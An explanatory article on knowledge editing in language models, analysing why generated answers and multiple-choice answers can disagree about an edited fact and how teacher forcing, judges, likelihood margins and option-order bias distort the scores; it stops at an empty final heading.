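# Surface compliance and surface failure: when a language model's generated answer and its multiple-choice answer disagree about an edited fact

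## What it means for a model's answer and its knowledge to disagree

Knowledge editing changes a language model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question and otherwise behaves as before. Developers want to do this because models pick up errors from their training text and go out of date, and retraining a large model to fix a few facts costs too much. A single change is called a knowledge edit, and a method that makes such changes is called an editor. To check whether an edit worked, researchers usually ask the model the question and read what it writes. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a second test, a multiple-choice question that offers both the old answer and the new one. The two tests can disagree, since an edited model may write the new answer but pick the old one from the list, or do the reverse.

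Gu and colleagues take the first kind of disagreement as a sign that the edit changed the model's words but not its knowledge. Whether that follows depends on how much a model's answers reveal about its stored knowledge.

### How weights hold a fact

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through a long series of matrix multiplications and other simple operations, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the numbers in those matrices, which are called weights. If a model with no search tool completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", the association must come from the weights, though no single weight represents it.

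The usual account gives much of the work to the feed-forward layers (also known as MLP layers), which process the model's internal representation of each token separately. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses the example of Michael Jordan. Once the model has processed both names, a feed-forward layer combines them into an internal signal for that one person, and this signal activates others that go with it, such as "plays basketball". Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write the same idea as a lookup. A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object. The layer turns the subject and relation into a vector $k$, the key, and a weight matrix $W$ turns the key into a vector $v$, the value, which carries the object:

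$$W k = v$$

To edit the fact, one replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta$, choosing $\Delta$ so that the same key now gives a different value.

Much of the early evidence for this picture comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each factual prompt. In the first run they recorded every internal state. In the second they added noise to the subject's tokens. In the third they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run, to measure how much of the right answer's probability this recovered. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. At that token the feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points and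 the attention layers, which move information between tokens, only 1.6.

They then built an editor, ROME, that rewrites one feed-forward matrix. They used it to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews this line of work and finds strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts.

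A successful edit does not show where the fact was stored. Hase and Bansal (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that they could change a fact by editing weights in a different place from where existing methods locate it. The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) suggests the same conclusion. So an edit might replace the old association, or it might leave it intact and add something that outweighs it on the question used for the edit. The model's answer to that question could be the same in both cases.

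### The three standard criteria

Researchers usually judge an edit on three sets of questions. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the edited question is "Which fictional universe does Super-man belong to?", the rephrasing is "In which fictional universe does Super-man exist?", and the unrelated question asks who has the most home runs in Major League Baseball history.

Efficacy is the share of edited questions to which the edited model gives the new answer. Write $x_e$ for the question, $y_e$ for the new answer and $\theta'$ for the weights after the edit. Then

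$$\text{Efficacy} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\left(y_e = \arg\max_{y'} P_{\theta'}(y' \mid x_e)\right)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the new answer is the model's most probable answer and 0 otherwise, and the formula averages over all edits. Generalization is the same average, computed on rephrasings of the question. Specificity measures whether the model still answers unrelated questions as it did before the edit.

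The names for these three ideas vary. *ROSE* (2026), which deals with models that process images as well as text, uses reliability, generality and locality. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) adds a fourth, portability, for questions one step of reasoning away from the edited fact. After an edit about who discovered an asteroid, such a question might ask for the discoverer's nationality.

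The usual specificity metrics compare the model's output with a reference answer from the dataset, not with the unedited model's output. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the unedited model often disagrees with that reference. Liu, Xu and colleagues sampled 2,000 of the unrelated questions in ZsRE, the question set that Gu and colleagues also used, and put them to the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its answers agreed with the reference on only about 33%. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, the unedited model scores 16.2% on specificity when they grade the text it generates, although it would score 100% by construction if the metric compared the edited model with the unedited one. A specificity score therefore means little without the unedited model's score for comparison.

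### Three editors

Gu and colleagues compare AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, three editors that write new facts into a model's weights. They leave out methods that keep edits in an external memory, because those do not change what the weights store. They also edit sequentially, so each batch of edits is applied to a model that earlier batches have already changed.

AlphaEdit computes a change $\Delta$ to the weights $W$ that gives the new answers, then projects it so that it barely affects the facts the model should keep. Fang and colleagues collect the keys of those facts in a matrix $K_0$, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and choose a projection $P$ with $\Delta P K_0 = 0$. Then $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0$, so the old keys still give the old values. This holds only approximately, because they also treat very small eigenvalues as zero.

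RLEdit trains a second network to convert the gradient for a new fact, the direction in which ordinary training would push the weights, into a weight change. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, train this network by reinforcement learning over whole sequences of edits. The reward rises when the new answer becomes more probable, and falls when unrelated answers shift, recent edits weaken or the weight change grows large.

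UltraEdit does without a second network. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, take one hidden state and one gradient for each fact, normalize them with running averages over all edits so far, and solve a single least-squares problem for the weight change. (The 2026 paper, which shares three authors with this one, describes UltraEdit as using "lightweight controller modules", but the published algorithm contains nothing of the kind.)

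### The example of 14 Irene

One item that Gu and colleagues print in full asks for the name of the person who discovered 14 Irene, a large asteroid in the main belt. It comes with three answers:

- The old answer, from the unedited model, is Aubert.
- The new answer, which the edit should install, is John Russell Hind. This is the correct one: Hind, an English astronomer, found the asteroid from London in May 1851.
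- The counterfactual answer is Karl Ludwig Harding. Harding was a real astronomer and discovered the asteroid Juno in 1804, but he died in 1834, so he cannot have discovered Irene.

Harding is not an option in the multiple-choice test. His name appears in other experiments, as the subject of misleading passages and as the target of a later edit.

The old answer, Aubert, looks much more like a guess than a memory. When Gu and colleagues had the unedited model write a passage in support of it, the passage described 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years, whose discovery by Aubert was a major breakthrough. They screened for unstable answers by giving the model its own passage, asking the question again, and keeping the item if the answer stayed the same. But this passage names Aubert, so the model could have copied the name from it. It is therefore safest to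 use "old answer" to mean what the unedited model produces, whether or not its weights held a settled fact.

### Four possible outcomes

For each edit, the model may give the new answer only when generating, only in multiple choice, in both formats, or in neither. The table illustrates these four outcomes using the asteroid. The entries are not reported results, because Gu's team published totals rather than the result for each question.

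| | Chooses Hind | Does not choose Hind |
|---|---|---|
| **Generates Hind** | Both tests count the edit as a success: the model writes "John Russell Hind" and picks Hind over Aubert. | **Surface compliance**: the model writes "John Russell Hind" but picks Aubert. |
| **Does not generate Hind** | **Surface failure**: the model writes "Aubert" but picks Hind. | Both tests count the edit as a failure: the model writes "Aubert" and picks Aubert. |

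Gu and colleagues call the new answer the "golden answer" and the multiple-choice test SA-MCQ (Self-Assessment Multiple Choice Question). They define surface compliance as when a model "generates the golden answer" in free generation "but fails to select the corresponding golden option in SA-MCQ". Surface failure is when the model "fails to generate the golden answer" in free generation "but successfully identifies the golden option". In free generation, the model writes each token from its own earlier output, as in ordinary use. Many published scores instead rely on teacher forcing, which shows the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer. Neither definition uses those scores.

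Each cell covers more cases than the example suggests. The generation score counts only exact matches with the reference, so "J. R. Hind" would fall in the bottom row even though it names the right man. One version of the multiple-choice test also has an "uncertain" option, and a model that picks it has chosen neither Hind nor Aubert.

### Behaviour and stored knowledge

Researchers infer what a model stores from its behaviour, because they can't look up a fact such as the discoverer of 14 Irene directly in its weights. Free generation and the multiple-choice test both measure behaviour. In free generation, the model is given a question and outputs a name; in the multiple-choice test, it is also given a list of options and outputs a letter.

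The worry that an edit might change only a model's words is older than the term "surface compliance". Meng and colleagues wrote on the ROME project page that "Knowing differs from saying," and proposed distinguishing the two by generalization and specificity. When they edited the attention layers at a later stage of the computation, the model did fairly well on the edited statements but failed completely on rephrasings. They interpreted this as saying without knowing. Their evidence was also behavioural, but it covered a wider range of prompts.

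Gu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a failed choice, that the model is "merely mimicking the target behavior without structurally overwriting its parametric ...", meaning the facts in its weights. This assumes that the model would choose Hind if Hind had replaced Aubert in the weights, which may not hold. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must also match what it has stored to one of the options and produce the right letter, and a long run of edits could damage that ability without restoring Aubert. The model might also favour the letter A, which is assigned to the old answer in the templates that Gu's team printed.

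A correct multiple-choice answer does not prove that the model has stored the fact either. Hind discovered ten asteroids, so a model that has not stored who discovered this one could still pick him because his name is associated with asteroids and Aubert's is not.

This reading could still be right. Hase and Bansal's result is compatible with an edit that works on the question while the old association survives elsewhere, and a multiple-choice question might elicit that association. But this is a hypothesis that needs testing. If the old memory is still there, the model should keep choosing Aubert when the two options swap letters, and other ways of asking should also produce Aubert. The effect should also be strongest on questions where the unedited model had a firm answer, which is doubtful for 14 Irene.

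## Scoring the answer the model generates

Both surface compliance and surface failure depend on whether the model generates the new answer. Researchers have scored this in several ways, and the same edited model can score high under one and low under another. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured an average success rate of 38.5% for editors that earlier papers had reported at about 96%.

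### Four choices behind one score

To test the edit about 14 Irene, a researcher has to choose what prompt to give the edited model, how to generate tokens from it, where to cut off the output, and how to compare the result with "John Russell Hind".

- **Prompt.** It can be the bare question or the question after an instruction such as "Please answer the question". Chat models also expect markers around the user's turn.
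- **Decoding.** This can be free generation or teacher forcing. Most editing papers use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token.
- **Cut-off.** The output can end after as many tokens as the reference answer has, at a fixed limit, or wherever the model stops by itself.
- **Scoring.** Strict exact match requires the output to equal the reference. A looser version, containment, looks for the reference anywhere in the output. A match ratio gives credit for each token that is right. A model judge is a second language model that reads the question, the reference and the output, and marks the output correct or incorrect.

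### How teacher forcing gives credit for a wrong answer

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_j$ for the $j$-th token of the reference answer and $\hat{y}_j$ for the token the model predicts there. Free generation and teacher forcing differ only in the earlier tokens that the model sees:

$$\text{free generation: } \hat{y}_j = \arg\max_v P_{\theta'}(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j}) \qquad \text{teacher forcing: } \hat{y}_j = \arg\max_v P_{\theta'}(v \mid x, y_{<j})$$

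In teacher forcing, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the evaluator appends the reference answer to the question and runs the model once to get a prediction at every position. A test took Gu and colleagues 0.05 minutes this way and 1.82 minutes with free generation.

Suppose that "John Russell Hind" is three tokens long and that an edit has only half worked. With made-up probabilities, teacher forcing might go like this:

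| Text the model sees | Most probable next token | Probability of the correct token | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the question | Aubert (0.50) | John (0.20) | no |
| the question + "John" | Russell (0.95) | Russell (0.95) | yes |
| the question + "John Russell" | Hind (0.95) | Hind (0.95) | yes |

In free generation this model writes "Aubert", which is wrong, but teacher forcing with a match ratio gives it two thirds of the credit. The last two predictions are easy because a model trained on text about the astronomer can complete "John Russell" without having learned what he discovered. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) raises the same problem for training edits: given the correct earlier tokens, a model can treat a new fact as a plausible continuation before it has learned the fact.

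But teacher forcing alone can't turn a wrong answer into a full pass. If all three predictions in the table were correct, greedy free generation from the same prompt would produce the same three tokens, since each would be the top choice after the ones before it. The inflation comes from the partial credit, and from the prompt and cut-off that usually accompany teacher forcing. Results from Yang and colleagues fit this. With a bare question and the output cut at the reference's length, the editor FT-M had a match ratio of 1.000 with or without teacher forcing, while a weaker editor, WISE, had 0.908 with it and 0.765 without it.

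Dropping teacher forcing therefore solves only part of the problem. *HoReN* (2026), which presents an editor, lets the model generate freely but still cuts the output to the length of the reference answer and reports the fraction of matching tokens.

Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, compared teacher forcing with free generation for AlphaEdit after hundreds of sequential edits from ZsRE. On the edited questions, AlphaEdit scored 0.882 with teacher forcing and 0.538 in free generation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.984 and 0.354 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On rephrased questions from another dataset, MQuAKE, its score on the Llama model was higher in free generation (0.514) than with teacher forcing (0.497). Jung and colleagues counted a generated reply as correct if it contained the target answer, so a reply that opens with "The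 answer is" can still pass, even though its first token would be counted as wrong under teacher forcing.

### The fall from 96% to 38.5%

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions, from three existing question-answering datasets. They tested six editors on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, except for one editor-model combination that did not work. FT-M fine-tunes the model on the new answer, MEND trains a second network to produce the weight change, and ROME and MEMIT rewrite feed-forward matrices. GRACE and WISE keep the original weights and store edits in an added memory. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, and the QAEdit tests used only questions the unedited model had got wrong. The 38.5% is the average over the six editors on Llama-2-7b-chat, where FT-M did best with 61.1% and GRACE worst with 1.2%.

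The new questions in QAEdit could have been harder, so Yang and colleagues also scored every edited model in two ways on two older datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact. The conventional method gave the model a bare question, used teacher forcing, cut the output off at the reference answer's length, and scored it by match ratio. Their "real-world" method put an instruction before the question, let the model generate freely and stop on its own, and used a model judge. Scoring explains most of the drop, because success also fell sharply on the older datasets. Averaged over editors and models, it fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, compared with 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit.

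They then changed one choice at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. The cut-off mattered a great deal. All the scores below come from free generation and a model judge:

| Editor | Bare question, cut at reference length | Bare question, natural stop | With instruction, cut at reference length | With instruction, natural stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.202 | 0.751 | 0.528 |
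| ROME | 0.954 | 0.478 | 0.783 | 0.556 |
| MEMIT | 0.886 | 0.461 | 0.704 | 0.529 |
| GRACE | 0.992 | 0.301 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| WISE | 0.700 | 0.046 | 0.482 | 0.108 |

When allowed to generate text until they stopped on their own, edited models often gave the new answer and kept going. One answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times in a row. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

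Yang and colleagues attribute the very low scores of GRACE and WISE mainly to wrong text after a correct answer. This fits WISE, which drops sharply in both natural-stop columns. It also explains GRACE's fall from 0.992 to 0.301 with a bare question. But adding an instruction before the question reduced GRACE's score to 0.003 even with the output cut short. GRACE looks up its stored edits by the model's internal state, and the added words probably change that state enough that the lookup misses and the new answer never appears.

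The 38.5% is also biased, because the judge must mark a repeated answer as incorrect. The Röntgen reply therefore fails even though the name is right. That reply would annoy a user, but it is poor evidence that the edit failed to install the fact. For the comparison with a multiple-choice test, it would be better to record separately whether the model gave the new answer and whether it stopped properly.

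Those results came from single edits. After 1,000 sequential edits from QAEdit, FT-M averaged 40.5% under the stricter scoring, and the other editors averaged about 3%. EasyEdit, the toolkit Yang and colleagues used to run the editors, added their evaluation in March 2025 but also kept teacher forcing.

### Answers that the model takes back

Text after the name can also contradict it. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example from a model edited with AlphaEdit, whose output first places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then denies this and places it in Paris. They call this self-refutation and used a model judge to count how often it happened. On direct questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate ranged from 4.1% to 29.3% across five editing methods. A test that cuts off the output after the new answer would pass all of these replies.

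As a control, Li and colleagues began unedited models' replies with the new answer. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct then contradicted itself up to 95.6% of the time, so a reply can start with the new answer even when the model holds only the old fact. Edited models contradicted themselves much less often. AlphaEdit's rate was close to 30% even after Li and colleagues added a harder prompt that named both answers. If edits only put a new name at the front of the reply, the rate would probably be closer to the control's.

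Teacher forcing also skips the reasoning that reasoning models write before they answer, because it puts the reference answer directly after the question. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "Spurious Success". In its example, a model that takes both images and text is given a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, and an edit fact that calls it Brasenose College, Oxford. Teacher forcing gives a nearly perfect score, but in free generation the model recognises the library, rejects the edit fact in its reasoning, and answers from the photograph.

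Huang and colleagues propose a stricter score, which requires both the new answer and a reasoning trace that relies on the edited fact. They compared it with teacher forcing for six editing methods on 200 edits. The gap between the two scores ranged from 5.5 to 99 percentage points on Vision-R1, a reasoning model, and stayed under 23 points on LLaVA-1.5, which does not write out its reasoning.

Some of this gap comes from damaged output rather than from models rejecting a fact. The 99-point gap occurred with WISE, which left Vision-R1 unable to produce its usual format and made 68% of its outputs repetitive or garbled. The clearest rejections came from a method that states the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights, so they don't concern knowledge edits in the sense used here. Fine-tuning with LoRA does change the weights, so its results are more relevant. On questions with a new photograph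 of the same subject, it scored 73.4% when the image was compatible with the edit and 43.2% when the image contradicted the edit.

### Scores for AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit

Gu and colleagues report efficacy under three kinds of scoring, along with a likelihood margin, for two models. Efficacy is in percent:

| Model and editor | Teacher forcing | Free generation, exact match | Model judge | Mean likelihood margin |
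|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct** | | | | |
| Unedited | 45.74 | 18.10 | 34.00 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16 | 78.00 | 84.40 | 14.40 |
| RLEdit | 93.60 | 72.50 | 58.90 | 8.17 |
| UltraEdit | 89.88 | 58.50 | 56.60 | 2.95 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | | | | |
| Unedited | 41.92 | 13.15 | 22.89 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 90.63 | 63.98 | 53.73 | 3.41 |
| RLEdit | 86.03 | 42.86 | 41.22 | 3.39 |
| UltraEdit | 74.20 | 23.29 | 31.33 | −7.28 |

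The first column is also labeled "exact match", but it probably gives partial credit, because a pass-or-fail score on 1,000 questions must be a multiple of 0.1%, and 96.16% is not. If both tests used the same prompt, the 22% of AlphaEdit's edits that failed free generation on LLaMA still got about 83% of their tokens right on average under teacher forcing.

The unedited model's 18.10% is surprisingly high. Gu and colleagues kept only questions on which the old and new answers differ, so an unedited model should hardly ever give the new one. They may have used a different prompt to collect the old answers. Whatever the reason, some of the edited models' successes may not be due to the edit, and for some questions the recorded old answer may not be what the unedited model writes in this test.

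A judge can be more lenient than exact match because it accepts "It was John Russell Hind" or a different spelling. This probably explains why the unedited LLaMA model scores 18.10% with exact match but 34.00% with a judge. A judge can also be stricter. On the same model, RLEdit scores 72.50% with exact match but 58.90% with a judge, so if both columns cover the same questions, at least 13.6% of its edits passed exact match and failed the judge. A competent judge would not reject an output identical to the reference, so the judge probably read a longer output with repetition or wrong information after the name. Gu and colleagues object to judging this way because evaluations often allow 512 tokens for answers that typically have fewer than five.

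Judges also make mistakes. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, rated 200 sets of outputs by hand and compared automatic scores with their ratings. On ZsRE, a judge based on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct agreed with the hand ratings 90.3% of the time, and containment agreed 88.2% of the time. A judge based on a smaller model, Mistral-7B, agreed only 62.5% of the time, so a weak judge can be much less accurate than string matching.

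### The likelihood margin

The likelihood margin compares the probabilities of the two answers without asking the model to write either. With $y_{\text{new}}$ and $y_{\text{old}}$ for the answers,

$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = \log P_{\theta'}(y_{\text{new}} \mid x) - \log P_{\theta'}(y_{\text{old}} \mid x)$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the correct tokens before it. In the made-up example above, "John Russell Hind" has probability $0.20 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.18$. If "Aubert" is a single token with probability 0.50, the margin is $\log(0.18/0.50) \approx -1.0$. This negative margin reveals the failure that teacher forcing mostly missed.

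With natural logarithms, $e^{\Delta}$ is the new answer's probability divided by the old one's. On LLaMA, UltraEdit's mean of 2.95 gives a ratio of about 19, RLEdit's 8.17 about 3,500, and AlphaEdit's 14.40 about 1.8 million. On Qwen, UltraEdit's mean of −7.28 makes the old answer about 1,450 times as probable as the new one. Because these ratios are computed from mean logarithms, a few extreme edits can change them a lot.

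A margin compares only two answers. If the edited model gives Hind a probability of 0.05, Aubert 0.001 and some third person 0.60, the margin is large, at 3.9, but the model writes the third name. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. On Qwen, AlphaEdit and RLEdit have almost the same mean margin, 3.41 and 3.39, but their free-generation scores are 21 points apart. Gu and colleagues also found that a large margin did not guarantee the new answer in multiple choice. They give no margins for the unedited models, so readers can't tell how much each edit changed the margin.

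Comparing likelihoods instead of checking generated text can change which editing method looks best. Pohl and colleagues tested four methods on CounterFact with GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. MEMIT ranked first when they checked which of two answers was more probable, third when they looked for the new answer in generated text, and last when they scored token by token with a match ratio.

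### Scoring errors that create false disagreements

An error in the generation test can put an edit in the wrong cell of the four-outcome table. If the test marks a wrong answer correct and the model picks Aubert in multiple choice, the edit looks like surface compliance. If the test marks a correct answer wrong and the model picks Hind, the edit looks like surface failure.

| Scoring error | Example | False result |
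|---|---|---|
| Partial credit under teacher forcing | The model would write "Aubert" but gets two of three tokens right | Surface compliance |
| Cut-off before a retraction | "John Russell Hind", followed by a correction to Aubert | Surface compliance |
| Containment in a long output | The model answers "Aubert" and later mentions John Russell Hind in another connection | Surface compliance |
| Strict exact match | "J. R. Hind" | Surface failure |
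| Cut-off too early | "The asteroid 14 Irene was discovered by" | Surface failure |
| Judge that penalises repetition | "John Russell Hind" three times | Surface failure |

The same errors can hide real disagreements. If a model writes "J. R. Hind" and picks Aubert, it shows surface compliance, but strict exact match records a plain failure.

Gu and colleagues' main chart compares the multiple-choice results with an average of all three efficacy scores, including the teacher-forced one, even though the definitions of surface compliance and surface failure don't involve teacher forcing. For UltraEdit on LLaMA, that average is 68.3%, almost ten points above the free-generation score, so the chart makes the gap between free generation and multiple choice look larger than it is.

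Pohl and colleagues found that containment produces more false passes once outputs exceed about 30 tokens. In one case a model had to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" with Rome. It wrote about the Italian Parliament and passed only because it later gave Rome, wrongly, as his birthplace. They also saw "Lithium" fail to match "lithium". Jung and colleagues limit outputs to 16 tokens, which avoids most accidental matches but would miss a later retraction. A test intended for comparison with multiple choice can deal with both problems by generating a longer output and scoring its beginning separately:

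- Use greedy free generation with the model's own chat template, and give the unedited model exactly the same prompts.
- Let the model stop by itself, with a limit of perhaps 64 tokens, and save the whole output. For a reasoning model, allow room for the reasoning and score the final answer.
- Look for the new answer in roughly the first 20 tokens of the reply, ignoring capitals and punctuation and accepting a list of alternative names.
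- Read the rest of the output for retractions, and record these separately from repetition and irrelevant text.
- Use teacher forcing and likelihood margins as extra information, never to decide whether the model generated the new answer.

A strong model can judge the outputs that string matching leaves unclear, with a hand-checked sample to measure its errors. Judging only those outputs also saves time. Gu and colleagues estimate that their judge would have taken 651 minutes without parallel processing.

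## Making the model choose between the old and the new answer

SA-MCQ gives the edited model the old and new answers as options, and the model responds with a letter. A run took Gu and colleagues 0.88 minutes, about half as long as free generation. But a model can store the fact and still return the wrong letter, and with two options, random guessing is right half the time.

### Building the question

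The old answer should be the unedited model's reply to the question, trimmed to the answer itself. Using the same prompt and greedy decoding as in the generation test keeps the two tests comparable. A question should be dropped if the reply is only another form of the new answer, such as "J. R. Hind", because both options would then be correct.

Gu and colleagues print a template for each version of the test. This is how the templates look for the asteroid question, with the instruction paraphrased:

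| Part of the prompt | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Pick the best option, using the given information and your own knowledge | The same, with permission to pick C "if you are truly uncertain" |
| Given information | (none) | (none) |
| Question | What is the name of the person who discovered 14 Irene? | The same |
| A | Aubert | Aubert |
| B | John Russell Hind | John Russell Hind |
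| C | – | I am uncertain / not sure |
| Last line | Answer with only the letter (A or B). | Answer with only the letter (A, B, or C). |

The information slot is for experiments that add passages to the prompt, and it stays empty in the plain test.

With two options, a model that favours neither answer must still pick one. The "uncertain" option, C, separates those cases from real preferences. Suppose the model generates Hind but doesn't choose him. Picking either Aubert or C fits the definition of surface compliance, but only picking Aubert gives some evidence that the old answer still competes with the new one.

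How often a model picks C also depends on the format. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false logic questions. Across three models, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. When Ling and colleagues removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right, against 50% for guessing. The models chose a random word such as "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown".

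Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions made little difference. *CARTE* (2026), which tests knowledge about France, also found that most competitive models rarely pick "I don't know". SA-MCQ has only two real options, like the true-or-false questions, but its questions are about facts, so it is hard to tell which result applies. Running both versions and comparing how often the edited and unedited models choose C is safest.

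### Recording the choice

A researcher can compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the model's next token, or let the model write a reply and search it for a letter. Gu and colleagues don't say which they did. The choice could matter because the edit makes the model more likely to follow this question with "John Russell Hind", so an edited model may write the name when asked for a letter. Comparing the two letters' probabilities hides this, since one letter will be more probable than the other even if both are very improbable.

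The rule for extracting the model's choice from its reply must distinguish an option label from the first letter of a word. A program that reads only the first character would record "Aubert" as A, which is right when Aubert is option A but wrong once the options are swapped. The rules in *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) avoid this error by looking for a letter in specific places, such as after "the answer is" or alone on a line, and ignoring any letter directly followed by another letter. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows a model replying with an option's text instead of its label, and finds that the extraction rule affects the final score.

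Some replies contain no clear choice. *AgentVQA* (2026) skips such questions and marks them unevaluated. In a test of editing, this would hide damage, because a model that often produces garbled text would be scored only on the questions it could still answer. Reporting unreadable replies as their own category is better. A reply that gives the text of exactly one option can count as a choice, but with a note that the model ignored the format.

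### What the test requires besides the fact

To choose Hind, the model must read both options, recognise one as the answer, match it to the right letter, and write only that letter. *MHGraphBench* (2026), a mental-health benchmark that accepts only letters as answers, warns that its scores partly measure whether a model can return a single valid letter.

A model can fail to match an answer to its letter even when it already has the answer. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. It included the model's own open-ended answer in the multiple-choice prompt, so the model only had to verify that answer and find the matching option. The model's choices still varied with the prompt format.

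A simple control for detecting this problem is to show the edited model the same two options and ask which one reads "John Russell Hind". Answering correctly requires no knowledge of asteroids, so if the model often fails, its SA-MCQ results are poor evidence about the edit.

### Option order and letter preference

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on up to 12 benchmarks, reordering the options so that each appeared once under each letter. When asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, Phi-3-mini, a small model, answered A in all four orders, whether A was "heat" (the correct answer), "electrical", "solar" or "light". In a more detailed test of eight models on four-option benchmarks, the chosen answer changed with the order on about 38% of questions.

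Ok and colleagues call this share the flip rate. They separately measure how unevenly the answers that change are spread across the letters. A model may flip often without favouring any letter overall, or flip rarely but nearly always choose A when it does.

With two options, there are only two possible orders, so each question falls into one of four groups. Let $n$ be the share of questions on which the model chooses the new answer in both orders, $o$ the share on which it chooses the old answer in both, and $a$ and $b$ the shares on which it picks A both times or B both times. Then

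$$\text{new-answer rate, new answer first} = n + a \qquad \text{new-answer rate, old answer first} = n + b$$

The two rates differ by $a - b$, which shows whether the model favours a letter. The flip rate is $a + b$, which cannot be calculated from the two rates alone.

Models differ in which letters they favour. *SCOPE* (2025) found that LLaMA models tended to pick the first option. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models the answer options from exam questions without the questions themselves, and Llama 3.1 8B picked A 92% of the time. Gu and colleagues used its predecessor, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. That model's preference is probably much weaker when it can see the question, since without the question it has little else to base a choice on. *CARTE* found that letter preference was strongest in models that scored near chance and in base models, which have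 no instruction training. A model damaged by many edits could also score near chance.

Researchers disagree about whether models favour an option's letter or its position in the list. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier work that attributes the bias mostly to the letter. But when Ovcharov replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic ones or digits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose the first option only 9–10% of the time, which suggests that position matters. Swapping the two answers in SA-MCQ guards against both biases, because each answer then appears once with each letter and once in each position.

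### The check on the unedited model

The printed templates put the old answer first, so a model that always picks option A would always choose the old answer, and every new answer it generated correctly would count as surface compliance. If the new answer came first, the same model would show no surface compliance.

Gu and colleagues did test the effect of order and wording, but only on the unedited Llama model. The table gives the percentage of new-answer choices, as a mean and standard deviation over three wordings:

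| Version | New answer first | Old answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 40.7 ± 2.29 | 38.4 ± 3.04 |
| Three options | 50.0 ± 2.66 | 51.3 ± 1.23 |

Reordering the options changed the averages by only 2.3 points with two options and 1.3 with three, so this model has no strong overall preference for A. Its choices on individual questions may still change with the order. With two options, $n + a = 40.7$ and $n + b = 38.4$, so the flip rate is $79.1 - 2n$. That could be anywhere from 2.3% (if $n$ is 38.4) to 79.1% (if $n$ is zero). Finding the actual rate would require the results for each question.

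The unedited model also chose the new answer on about 40% of two-option questions, although the old answer was supposed to be its own answer. So a model's generated and multiple-choice answers can disagree even without an edit. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) cites earlier work that found low consistency between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. One likely reason for the disagreement in this dataset is that many old answers are guesses like "Aubert", while the new answers are mostly true.

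The new answer's share was about 11 points higher with three options than with two, which is odd because an extra option should take choices away from the others. Perhaps Gu and colleagues left the "uncertain" replies out of the total, or perhaps the extra option changed how the model chose between A and B. Either way, scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Edited models need their own order check. Ok and colleagues found that flips are concentrated on questions where the two leading options have similar probabilities. An edit that raises Hind's probability only to about Aubert's would create such a question. They also found that post-trained models, whose weights had changed through further training, usually flipped less than their base models, but in some cases their remaining flips favoured particular letters more strongly. A long series of edits could also change a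 model's letter preference, and a check done before editing would miss this.

### Choosing without the question

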